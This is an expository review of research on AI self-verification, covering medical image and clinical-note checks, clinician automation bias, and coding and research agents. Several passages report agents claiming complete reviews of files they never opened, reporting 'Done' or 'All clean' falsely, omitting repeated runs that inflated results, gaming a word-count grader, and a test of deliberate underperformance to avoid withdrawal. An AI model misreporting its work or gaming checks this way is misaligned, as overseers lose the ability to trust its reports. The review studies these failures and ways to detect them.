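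Jin and colleagues measured how well models check their own answers to questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows or where a finding lies. Their audit, VeriMap, covered five public sets of questions and six small open-weight models, three of them specialised in medicine. Each model answered a question, then judged its answer in a fresh context with the image, the question and the answer, but no answer key.

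On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. Their verdicts were wrong 48.5% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would be. In 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, they accepted wrong answers at a higher rate than they rejected right ones. A separate model labeled the answers right or wrong by comparing them with the answer key. Its labels seem sound, since an expert who rechecked 100 of them agreed with 98.

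Medical images may be an especially hard case. In a smaller comparison of five models, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones, so the 71.0% figure shouldn't be applied to other kinds of images.

The fresh context should have removed most self-attribution bias. To test whether models still favoured their own mistakes, Jin and colleagues had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written them. After adjusting for how readily each verifier accepted wrong answers in general, and how plausible each generator's mistakes were to all verifiers, every model accepted its own errors more readily than other models' errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53.

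An odds ratio compares odds, not percentages. If a verifier accepts 60% of other models' errors, the odds of acceptance are 60 to 40, or 1.5. An odds ratio of 2.32 raises the odds for its own errors to about 3.5, which means it accepts 78% of them. With an odds ratio of 8.53, it accepts 93%.

Since the models had no label to go by, shared error is the most likely explanation. A model that mistakes the shadow of a rib for a nodule will probably make the same mistake when it checks. Familiar wording may also contribute, as it may in self-preference. Either way, if a verifier from another developer reads images at least as well as the generator, it could have a bigger advantage here than the few percentage points it gained in code review.

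### Why looking again did not help

One possible reason for the false acceptances is that the models barely used the image. Jin and colleagues tested this by replacing each image with the most similar one in the same dataset for the same type of question. The models still approved 66.4% of the wrong answers they had approved before, and 70.4% of the right ones. Some approvals should remain, because two similar scans can have the same correct answer. But the swap removed approvals of wrong answers only slightly more often than approvals of right ones, so whether a model's verdict depends on the image is weak evidence of whether it is correct.

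Another possible reason is that seeing the proposed answer sways the model. When the researchers hid it and asked the question again, the models gave the same wrong answer, or one compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases. On all five datasets, approving answers that matched the second attempt let through more errors than asking the model whether its answer was right.

Repeating the check didn't reduce errors either. In a further experiment, the models used their own verdicts as feedback over five rounds of revision. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of initially wrong answers ended up wrong but approved, and the models corrected only 1.5% to 5.9%. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

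### MirageCheck

Jin and colleagues concluded that the model needs a narrower question whose answer could show that the original answer is wrong. They built a procedure called MirageCheck that makes the model generate and answer such a question whenever it has approved its original answer.

In an invented example, a model reads a chest X-ray to find where a patient's breathing tube ends. It answers that the tube ends in the windpipe, then approves that answer. In fact, the tube has gone too far and ends in the main airway of the right lung.

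1. Contrast. In a fresh context, the model answers the question again without its first answer, and this time it says the right airway. It then turns the disagreement into a neutral instruction: find the tip of the tube and the point where the windpipe divides, and report which is lower.
2. Measure. A new session receives only the image and that instruction. It reports that the tip is lower, and the software stores the report unchanged.
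3. Bind. A last session receives the report and the two answers in random order, and chooses the answer that the report supports. It chooses the right airway, so the software withdraws the approval.

The second answer doesn't count as a vote. If the report had put the tip above the division, the first answer would have remained approved. The same model does every step, with no extra training or answer key, so it can still misread the image at the second step.

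Jin and colleagues report that MirageCheck lowered false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best rival method, in which the model describes the image before it sees the answer it must judge. But the averages they give are 58.9% for the rival and 39.5% for MirageCheck, a difference of 19.4 points. All three of MirageCheck's steps seem to matter. On part of one dataset, leaving out the contrast step raised false acceptance from 53.0% to 72.4%, and leaving out either of the others raised it to 68.8%.

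The stricter check also rejected many more right answers. Jin and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, and the false rejection rate follows from it:

false rejection = 2 × (1 − balanced accuracy) − false acceptance

This gives a false rejection rate of about 16% with ordinary self-checking and about 38% with MirageCheck. Balanced accuracy still rose from 55.5% to 61.2%, so the models got better at telling right answers from wrong ones rather than just rejecting more of everything. But a check that passes four in ten errors and rejects nearly four in ten correct answers isn't reliable enough to be the only basis for releasing medical findings. When the models used MirageCheck as feedback over five rounds, it prevented the loss of accuracy but produced no gain.

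The 71.0% figure comes from small models. Jin and colleagues did not test frontier models, which may accept far fewer of their own errors. Asking for a specific observation worked better than asking for another opinion, and that result is probably more general.

### Checking a draft against the patient's record

A hospital summary can be easier to check than a scan, because the notes it came from still exist. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-check that uses those notes. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, summarized 100 patients' hospital stays and then checked its own summaries. It split each summary into separate statements. For each statement, search software found up to 50 relevant facts in the patient's record, and the model decided whether they supported the statement, failed to support it or did not address it.

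In one summary, the model had written that a patient needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. The check flagged the statement because, according to the nursing notes, the tube was for a planned procedure. The model could catch this error because the check gave it the relevant notes, whereas it would have found nothing wrong by rereading the summary alone.

To measure the check's accuracy, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements from AI-written and human-written summaries. Three clinicians labelled each statement, taking about two and a half minutes per judgment, and no hospital could do this for every note. In its best configuration, the model matched the clinicians' consensus on 92.7% of sentences in the AI-written summaries. Clinicians agreed with one another on 84.7% of the same sentences.

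That comparison slightly favors the model, because its score comes from matching a majority vote, which is steadier than any one clinician's judgment. Agreement also doesn't measure false acceptance. The record supported most statements in the AI-written summaries, so a verifier that approved all of them would agree with the clinicians most of the time. The clinicians were much less consistent about doubtful cases. Among short claims from AI-written summaries that at least one clinician had marked as unsupported, their agreement was only 34.0%, though selecting disputed claims is bound to lower the figure.

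The check also assumes the record is correct, so a summary that repeats a mistaken diagnosis from an old note will pass. It can also flag a true statement as unsupported when a clinician knows something that nobody wrote down. Agreement on whether the record supported a short claim was 79.2% for summaries written by people, who had talked to the patient and read notes from other wards. Chung and colleagues warn that performance may drop in the same way once a clinician edits an AI draft, because the check may flag correct additions as unsupported. They used only one model as the judge, so their results don't show whether a different model would have caught more.

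### Advice to a patient

In *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026) had GPT-4o answer a patient's question and then check its own answer with no record to consult. The patient was a fictional 23-year-old woman who takes isotretinoin, an acne drug that can harm a fetus, and who thinks she may be pregnant. GPT-4o checked its answer twice, once for false claims and once for contradictions.

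Three pharmacists found 16 claims in the answer and rated 13 as true and 3 as mostly true. GPT-4o found 13 claims and rated them all as true. It missed the most dangerous fault, a contradiction about when to stop the drug. An early passage advised stopping after a positive pregnancy test, but the conclusion advised stopping immediately, which the pharmacists thought was right. The check for contradictions instead produced suggestions for additions, such as mental health support and more sensitive pregnancy tests.

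Another model, OpenBioLLM-70B, checked the same answer and also rated every claim it found as true, so the failure doesn't look like leniency towards GPT-4o's own work. But GPT-4o matched the pharmacists on all 20 isolated statements about drugs, half of them false, so its knowledge of drugs was evidently good. Noticing that two passages would lead a worried patient to do different things is a separate skill, which checking claims one at a time doesn't test. This was a single invented case, with models from 2024, and Ryan and colleagues conclude that experts still need to check the answers.

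### Missing information

None of these text checks tests for omissions. VeriFact checks the statements in the summary, so it can't detect information the summary leaves out. Ryan and colleagues' prompts covered truth and consistency, and only the pharmacists looked for omissions.

Omissions are common, though. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. In the figures it cites, 1.47% of the sentences in a note contained invented content, and 3.45% of the sentences in a transcript contained content that the note left out. Inventions were serious more often (44%) than omissions (16.7%). That works out to roughly six serious inventions per thousand note sentences and six serious omissions per thousand transcript sentences, so a check that looks only for unsupported statements may miss about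 half of the serious errors.

Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2026), in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, checked AI-written discharge summaries for omissions. For each of 30 patients at Stanford, senior doctors chose in advance three facts that any summary had to contain, such as a new diagnosis or an essential follow-up appointment. A jury of ten different models then voted on whether each AI-written summary included each fact.

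Seven physicians judged 60 of the summaries in the same way, and their majority vote served as the standard. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0% when two judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 100% when they always agree. On summaries by GPT-4o, the jury reached 81%, while the average physician, compared with the other six, reached 67%. On summaries by DeepSeek-R1, the jury reached 75%, two points above the average physician. No single model in the jury did as well as the whole jury.

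This is mainly a test of cross-model review, although a smaller jury of three, which also did about as well as a physician, included DeepSeek-R1, one of the two models that wrote the summaries. The task was much easier than open-ended checking because doctors had already chosen the facts, which is the hard part. Grolleau and colleagues acknowledge that an omission no doctor had thought to list would still go unnoticed.

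The jury found that summaries GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt contained only 48% of the listed facts. The share rose to 65% when the model followed a longer procedure, working through the notes one by one and then checking its summary for unsupported claims. Since that final check looked for unsupported claims rather than missing facts, most of the gain probably came from rereading the notes.

Models are much less accurate at judging whether an answer omits something important when nobody has listed the important facts beforehand. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Diekmann and others in which five open-weight models judged 1,080 answers to patients' questions. Their average accuracy was 97.6% on whether an answer agreed with scientific consensus, but 68.2% on whether it lacked something important. One model's accuracy on missing content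 was 13%.

A check can find omissions if it starts from the record and looks for its details in the draft, as in the Chinese prototype for thyroid surgery summaries. The model still has to decide which missing details matter, and Diekmann's models were often wrong about whether something important was missing.

### Clinicians who follow wrong advice

Hospitals usually rely on a clinician to catch what the software misses. The clinician doesn't share the model's training, but reading the model's answer first can bias their judgment towards it.

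Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured how strong this pull can be. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. They also saw a category that supposedly came from a new AI system. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, gives the results by experience:

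| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the AI system's suggestion was wrong. As Sánchez points out, the experiment shows that bad advice can mislead radiologists, but not how often it does so at work. The researchers made up the AI system, had it give wrong suggestions on 30% of the later cases, and asked for readings that affected no patient.

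The absence of an AI warning can also mislead clinicians. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The group of readers was small, and the set contained an unusually high number of AI errors. Still, clinicians who are told that a draft has passed the software's self-check could similarly search less carefully and miss errors they would otherwise have found, although none of these experiments tested the effect of reporting a passed self-check.

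In another experiment, the same bad advice misled physicians about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. Training doesn't fully protect physicians from bad advice either. In a trial with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, those who received model advice with serious errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered advice. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course helped.

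### What clinicians change in drafts

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how clinicians edit AI drafts for their own patients in ordinary work. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, they compared AI scribes' drafts with the final notes from 200 visits to clinics at the University of California, Irvine. They divided the changes into 713 units, each of which could involve several kinds of content.

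| What the edit changed | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and other orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Terminology | 11.6% |
| Language style | 7.2% |

Clinicians' edits mostly changed the medical content rather than the wording. In one example, a draft gave the dose of the epilepsy drug Keppra as "one pump" twice a day, and the clinician changed it to 500 mg. In another, the clinician changed "due to" to "likely due to", which made the stated cause probable rather than settled. Many edits added missing detail without correcting anything false.

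A false acceptance rate can't be calculated from these figures, because the sample contained only drafts that clinicians had edited, and the researchers counted the changes clinicians made, not the errors they left in. For example, a clinician who corrects a dose may overlook an invented symptom in the next line.

Direct measurements of draft quality tend to cover a small share of the drafts. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. The physicians filled in a survey about omissions, invented content and other errors for 356 of those notes, or 4.7%.

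O'Kane and colleagues report more direct evidence that review removes errors. In notes produced by speech recognition, human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, a much larger improvement than any self-check of images achieved in VeriMap. This may not carry over fully to notes written by a language model, because a misheard word often looks odd, whereas a language model's mistake usually sits in a fluent sentence. They also warn that omissions are hard to spot, because the reader has to notice what is missing.

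Review also takes time. Clinicians in one simulation needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. Comparing the notes of two AI scribes to find errors may not save much time, because different products agreed on only 35.8% of statements about the same consultation, and a clinician would have to sort through many harmless differences.

### Replies to patients' messages

Many clinics let patients write to their doctors through a website, and AI models now draft some of the replies. Ryan and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and others in which an AI drafted replies to 156 simulated messages to a cancer radiotherapy service. If sent unedited, 7.1% of the drafts risked severe harm and 0.6% (one draft) risked death. Most of these harmful drafts understated how urgent the patient's situation was.

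Such a draft can be dangerous even if every sentence in it is true, so a check that verifies statements one by one is likely to miss the danger. A doctor who knows that the patient had chemotherapy last week may see at once that a fever needs urgent care.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians in real pilots rarely used the drafts and almost always had to edit them before sending. This suggests that clinicians don't approve drafts without checking them, at least in early trials where volunteers were paying attention to a new tool. But the need for edits doesn't show that clinicians found the dangerous errors, because someone can shorten a message and soften its tone while leaving the bad advice in place.

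Careful review also reduces the benefit of having a draft. The pilots did not consistently save time, though many clinicians felt less burdened. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports, from an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care doctors, that correcting errors in AI drafts can take up doctors' time. A clinic that judges the tool by how much time it saves therefore gives its doctors a reason to read drafts less closely.

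### What a clinician adds

The strongest argument for having a clinician check the work is that clinicians can have information the model lacks. In VeriFact's data, the people who wrote summaries had spoken with patients and colleagues and could consult notes that the model never received. The model could not have learned what was said in those conversations by rechecking its work. A clinician can also confirm an uncertain statement by asking the patient.

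Clinicians also answer for the result. According to Sánchez, the body that handles negligence claims for the NHS in England has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. In a Radiological Society of North America press release about the mammogram experiment, Dratsch suggests that readers who feel accountable for their decisions may be less prone to automation bias. The experiment couldn't test this because the readings had no consequences. Fear of blame doesn't always encourage scepticism, since, as Sánchez notes, a clinician might be liable for dismissing a right recommendation as well as for following a wrong one.

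People and AI can work well together when the system is good and its output is easy to check. The best evidence is a Swedish trial called MASAI, in which 105,934 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by two readers, as usual. Sánchez reports that reading with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Reading with AI didn't seem to miss more cancers, since 1.55 per 1,000 women had cancers found between screenings, compared with 1.76 without AI. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

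The results of MASAI and the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues are compatible. Readers may follow a system's bad suggestions in both settings, but a system that is seldom wrong makes few of them. The harm from automation bias therefore depends as much on the system's error rate as on the reader's vigilance.

Doctors have gained less from AI on open-ended diagnosis. In a trial with 50 physicians and six written cases, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians therefore didn't benefit from much of what the model got right, perhaps because they dismissed correct suggestions or asked poor questions, though the trial didn't establish which. Like other verifiers, a person can reject correct answers as well as accept wrong ones.

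Sánchez offers an explanation for the difference between the two tasks but stresses that nobody has tested it. A reader can quickly inspect the spot marked on a mammogram, but a diagnosis in fluent prose has no comparable spot to inspect, and checking it takes about as much thought as making it. Whether a model can check its own work also depends on whether checking is easier than producing the answer. MirageCheck's second step makes checking easier by reducing a question about an image to one observation.

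Relying on AI might also make the people who check it less skilled. At four endoscopy centres in Poland, 19 experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI detection and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without a control group, so a change in the mix of patients could explain the fall.

Even an excellent reviewer can't detect some failures by checking one case at a time, because they show up only across many patients. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before any independent evaluation. When researchers checked its alerts against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Its AUROC was 0.63. Doctors had been responding to those alerts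 one patient at a time, and they couldn't have learned from any single patient how often the program was wrong.

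## Agents' reports compared with what they did

The software that runs a coding agent usually logs every file the agent opens, every command it runs and every result that comes back. Researchers can therefore compare what an agent predicts or reports with what happened, across hundreds of tasks.

### Predictions of success

If an agent could predict which of its patches would work, it could send the doubtful ones to a person. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can make such predictions, using 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. One agent wrote a patch for each task. A second agent, using the same model in a fresh context, read the patch and the surrounding code but could not edit them. It then estimated the probability that the patch was correct.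 Another agent did the same but was told to look for bugs first.

| Model | Patches that worked | Average prediction, ordinary review | Average prediction, bug-hunting review | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, bug-hunting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 61% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 62% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 47% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Ordinary reviewers overestimated the success rate by 34 to 55 percentage points. A developer with enough past results could correct for that. The low AUROC is harder to fix because the scores barely separate working patches from failing ones, so no threshold helps much. The AUROCs are far below the 0.99 that Khullar and colleagues reported for a fresh context, although these tasks are harder and the models differ.

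Seeing the patch may have made the predictions worse. For all three models, agents that estimated the chance of success before anyone wrote code had a slightly higher AUROC (0.53 to 0.64) than agents that saw the patch, though none of the differences was statistically significant. In one task, an agent gave a 45% chance beforehand because the solution depended on knowing the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewer gave 82% after reading a plausible patch, which failed.

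Favouritism doesn't explain the overconfidence. On 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini both scored GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, and each was overconfident about both sets.

### Asking for bugs instead of confirmation

Bug-hunting sometimes worked as intended. Another failed patch, for a library catalogue, added an identifier to the fields that a search retrieves. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer found that a later step would still drop the identifier from the results, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

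Across the experiment, the false acceptance rate at a threshold of 0.7, meaning the share of failing patches that reviewers scored at 0.7 or higher, fell from 72% to 45%. A reviewer could produce the same drop just by subtracting 12 points from every score, which would also reject more working patches and would not separate good work from bad any better. The average prediction would also move closer to the truth, because most patches failed and the original scores were too high.

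GPT-5.2-Codex's scores changed in almost exactly this way. The bug-hunting prompt lowered them by an average of 12 points for failing patches and 11 for working ones. A developer could have got the same benefit by raising the threshold, without paying for the longer review, which cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23. Gemini's scores fell by 18 points for failing patches and 5 for working ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8, so those reviewers do seem to have found real faults. But neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09), because there were only 22 working patches from Gemini and 27 from Claude. The prompt is cheap enough to try, but a team should measure its effect on the scores of good work before relying on it.

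Agents may be overconfident partly because they get error messages for some kinds of mistake and not others. Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 handle orders, purchases and staff leave for a fictional company by writing code for its business software. Using a wrong field name produced an immediate error message, but breaking a company rule produced none. In one task, the agent had to buy only from American suppliers. The database listed each supplier's country, but the agent picked suppliers with words such as "American" or "Northern" in their names, and its code ran without errors. Ivanov and colleagues give no count, but write that the agent "almost always reported success", whether or not it had followed the rules.

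### False reports and failed work

An agent can fail at a task and report accurately on what it did, or succeed and report falsely. One agent correctly created four files for a to-do list that already had six, then reported that the number of pending items had risen from 6 to 14.

The opposite case is common in *AgentSWE*, by Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents for jobs such as translating scientific papers. The builder can test its product on two example cases, and the researchers then run it on six hidden ones. Eleven of the products scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples but averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. If the builder of one of these products reports its score on the examples, the report is accurate even though the product doesn't work.

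Wang and colleagues also compared the builders' final reports with their records. The records contradicted a claim of completion in 6 of 42 reports on newly built agents and 3 of 19 reports on attempts to improve an existing agent. They contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an agent's admission of failure is more reliable than its claim of success.

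### OverclaimBench

An agent's record can show whether it opened a file, even when it can't show whether its work is right. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, OverclaimBench, that relies on this. Twelve models carried out five reviews, including a security audit of 100 files, a check of 240 mathematical proofs and a sprint-planning brief based on 519 documents. Each collection was short enough for any of the proprietary models to process at once. The researchers asked each agent to explain how it had scoped its review.

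The researchers established what each agent had read as follows:

1. Before the test, software lists the lines that occur in only one file of the collection, ignoring capitals, punctuation and spacing.
2. After each run, it searches for those lines in everything the agent's tools returned, including the results of any helper agents.
3. A file counts as opened if at least one of its unique lines turns up. Its name in a list of files is not enough.
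4. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, receives the final report and the list of unopened files. It decides whether the report admits the gap, leaves it out or claims a complete review.

Only the last step involves a model's judgment. The rule in the third step is lenient toward the agents, since 17.8% of the runs that opened every file read fewer than half the lines.

In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. Smyth and colleagues call such a run misleading if the agent's report omits this fact or claims that the review was complete, and 80.4% of the incomplete runs were misleading. The table shows results for six of the models.

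| Model | Runs that opened every file | Incomplete runs: gap admitted | Gap left out | Complete review claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

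Grok-4.6 rarely made an explicit false claim, but it usually didn't mention what it had skipped. Counting only false statements would make it appear much more reliable than it was. Gemini's figures come from two of the reviews, because it refused the three that involved code.

Each collection also contained one to four planted defects. Agents that opened every file missed 32.4% of them, agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%, and agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8%. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not, so the misses came from unread evidence, not from the false claims. The false claims do harm afterwards, because someone who believes the review was complete has no reason to look again.

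Another experiment with six of the models compared runs that had to share the reading among helper agents with runs that could not use helpers. With helpers, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of those reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Smyth and colleagues conclude that helpers did not make the reporting more honest. This is true of the incomplete reviews, but misleading reports still fell from about 46% to 31% of all runs because fewer reviews were incomplete.

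A log can show that a model opened a file and received its text, but not whether the model checked that text properly. When the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof and asked it to sign off, some runs approved the proof after restating the bad step in its correct form. Their reports stated that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without one. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking what was on the page.

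These rates probably overstate how often agents overclaim in ordinary use. Smyth and colleagues developed the tasks by testing them on Claude Opus models, and chose large, scattered collections partly because simpler ones did not reliably lead agents to overclaim.

### Reports to real developers

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 work reports from ordinary use. The reports were sampled from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents in public software projects. One researcher compared each report with the earlier conversation and the agent's records, and another verified the result. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57.

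"Unfaithful" is a broader category than OverclaimBench's "overclaiming". It includes claims that the records contradict and claims that go further than the records support, such as a guess about a bug's cause presented as established. The developers had chosen to share their logs, so they may not be typical.

Yang and colleagues separately classified 339 claims that an agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, though often much of the work was real. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded to the wrong copy of the project, so the pull request the user cared about had not changed. Another ran a code checker, filtered the output down to a line showing 236 files checked and no fixes applied, and reported "All clean". That line can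 appear even when the checker has found problems, and a later check found a formatting error.

Resolving an agent's false claim took a median of three more messages from the user and about six minutes of recorded agent time, counting only cases that a user had noticed. If nobody challenges a false claim, the next person or agent to work on the project may take it as fact.

### Checking claims against the records

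Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra. Given a report and the log of everything that happened before it, FaithDetector picks out the checkable claims, compares each with the log and returns a verdict with the evidence for it. The types of error found in the challenged claims guide what it looks for. For comparison, they gave GPT-6 Astra the same report and log and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims.

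FaithDetector reached a macro-F1 of 93.06% on 2,356 claims, compared with 80.42% for the plain request. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for spotting unfaithful claims and for recognising faithful ones. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 9.7 to 15.5 percentage points.

FaithDetector missed 13% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 40% for the plain request. It also wrongly flagged fewer faithful claims, 2% instead of about 4%. It was therefore better at telling faithful claims from unfaithful ones, whereas the bug-hunting prompt with GPT-5.2-Codex only made the model stricter. Like VeriFact, FaithDetector gives the model separate statements and a record to compare them with.

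The experiment doesn't show which part of the procedure helped most. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that their labels may share errors with the detector. Some of the detector's false alarms came from requiring too much proof. In one case, it flagged a claim that an installation command had created a file because the agent hadn't checked for the file afterwards, even though the command normally creates it.

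### Research write-ups

A write-up can mislead without containing a false sentence. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a better way of training language models. The researchers compared the results with a recent human-developed method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain once the researchers allowed for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

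Both models reported better results than that. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that they would get a good score by chance. If a useless method's scores are normally distributed around zero, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 standard deviations above zero. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out. Both write-ups also described the new methods in detail but barely acknowledged the older work behind them.

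Owen and Bye note that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", so a detector that checks one claim at a time could approve most of the sentences in them. To find what was left out, a reviewer has to start from the log and ask which events a reader would need to know about, as with omissions from hospital summaries. Newer models had the same problem. GPT-6 Astra based its method on the human researchers' work, which it had probably seen in training, and searched the code for the method's name, but never mentioned that work.

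### Why a false report does not show intent

A model deceives someone only if it treats a claim as false and makes it in order to mislead. Failed work is no evidence of that, since the agent may not have noticed the failure, and a false report is not enough to show it. OverclaimBench's records show that certain files never reached the model, but not whether the model took this into account when it wrote that it had read everything. Smyth and colleagues deliberately leave intent out of their definition of overclaiming.

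They suggest two other explanations but tested neither. Training may reward reports that look complete, because the grader cannot see the work and gives lower marks to reports that admit gaps. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that the models always did what they reported. In that case, a model could learn to report finished work without learning that the report depends on the work.

The Epoch AI experiment comes closer to showing that a model knew what it was doing. Both models wrote in their reasoning that the repeated runs would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described some as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Even so, Owen and Bye consider it unclear whether this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Someone deciding whether to release the work doesn't need to know which, because a false report is equally unreliable in each case, but a developer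 trying to prevent false reports does, because a confused model and one that has learned to please its grader need different training.

### Training a model to confess

If training rewards reports that look complete, a developer could reward honesty separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) makes the best case so far that a model's own report can be useful. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way:

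1. The model answers a request and earns a reward for the answer as usual.
2. A further message asks for a confession. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one and names any doubts.
3. A separate model scores the confession for honesty alone.
4. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so the model loses nothing by admitting that it cheated.

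The grader that scores confessions can make mistakes too, so a model might learn to fool it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that telling the truth will usually be easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the task grader with a fake solution. Cheating on the task then earns more reward on average. An honest confession only has to point to the trick, which is easy to verify. If a false confession would fool the confession grader half the time, an honest one earns more reward on average as long as the grader accepts it more than half the time.

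OpenAI trained a model using a grader that was bad at counting words. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of its actual length, and the grader accepted wrong answers more and more often. The same weak grader scored the model's confessions, in which it reported on its own work, yet these became more accurate. By the end of training, the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

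Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, OpenAI reports a 4.4% average probability that the model broke its instructions and did not confess. As worded, this is a share of all responses, so it is not directly comparable with a false acceptance rate. If the model broke its instructions in a fifth of responses, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those.

In a later comparison, Barak and colleagues found that training made the model more likely to count its bad behaviour as a failure instead of only expressing uncertainty about it. Results seemed to get worse on one test of whether the model would deliberately underperform to avoid being withdrawn from use. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say why. The researchers also warn that a model may confess honestly to what it is asked about and leave out problems nobody thought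 to ask about.

The method reports bad behaviour but doesn't prevent it, and OpenAI describes it as a small-scale proof of concept. An earlier attempt to train models to be honest in their main answers didn't solve the problem. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI had rewarded models for admitting failure on impossible tasks before releasing GPT-5.6, but the three GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. OverclaimBench covered only the ordinary reports, so it doesn't show what those models would have written in a separate confession.

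Confessions failed mostly when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realised it had made a mistake, which limits their value as a check on the quality of work. An agent that had skipped its tests might well admit it. But the agent that misunderstood the user numbers in the shared cache would have nothing to confess, because it believed its fix worked.

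## Evidence from review systems in use and from incidents

Some companies that use AI models to review code and approve agents' actions have published data on the results. This work is more varied than any benchmark, but most of it has no answer key, so the data usually show what a reviewer flagged and how people responded, not how many errors the reviewer missed.

### How often AI reviews AI

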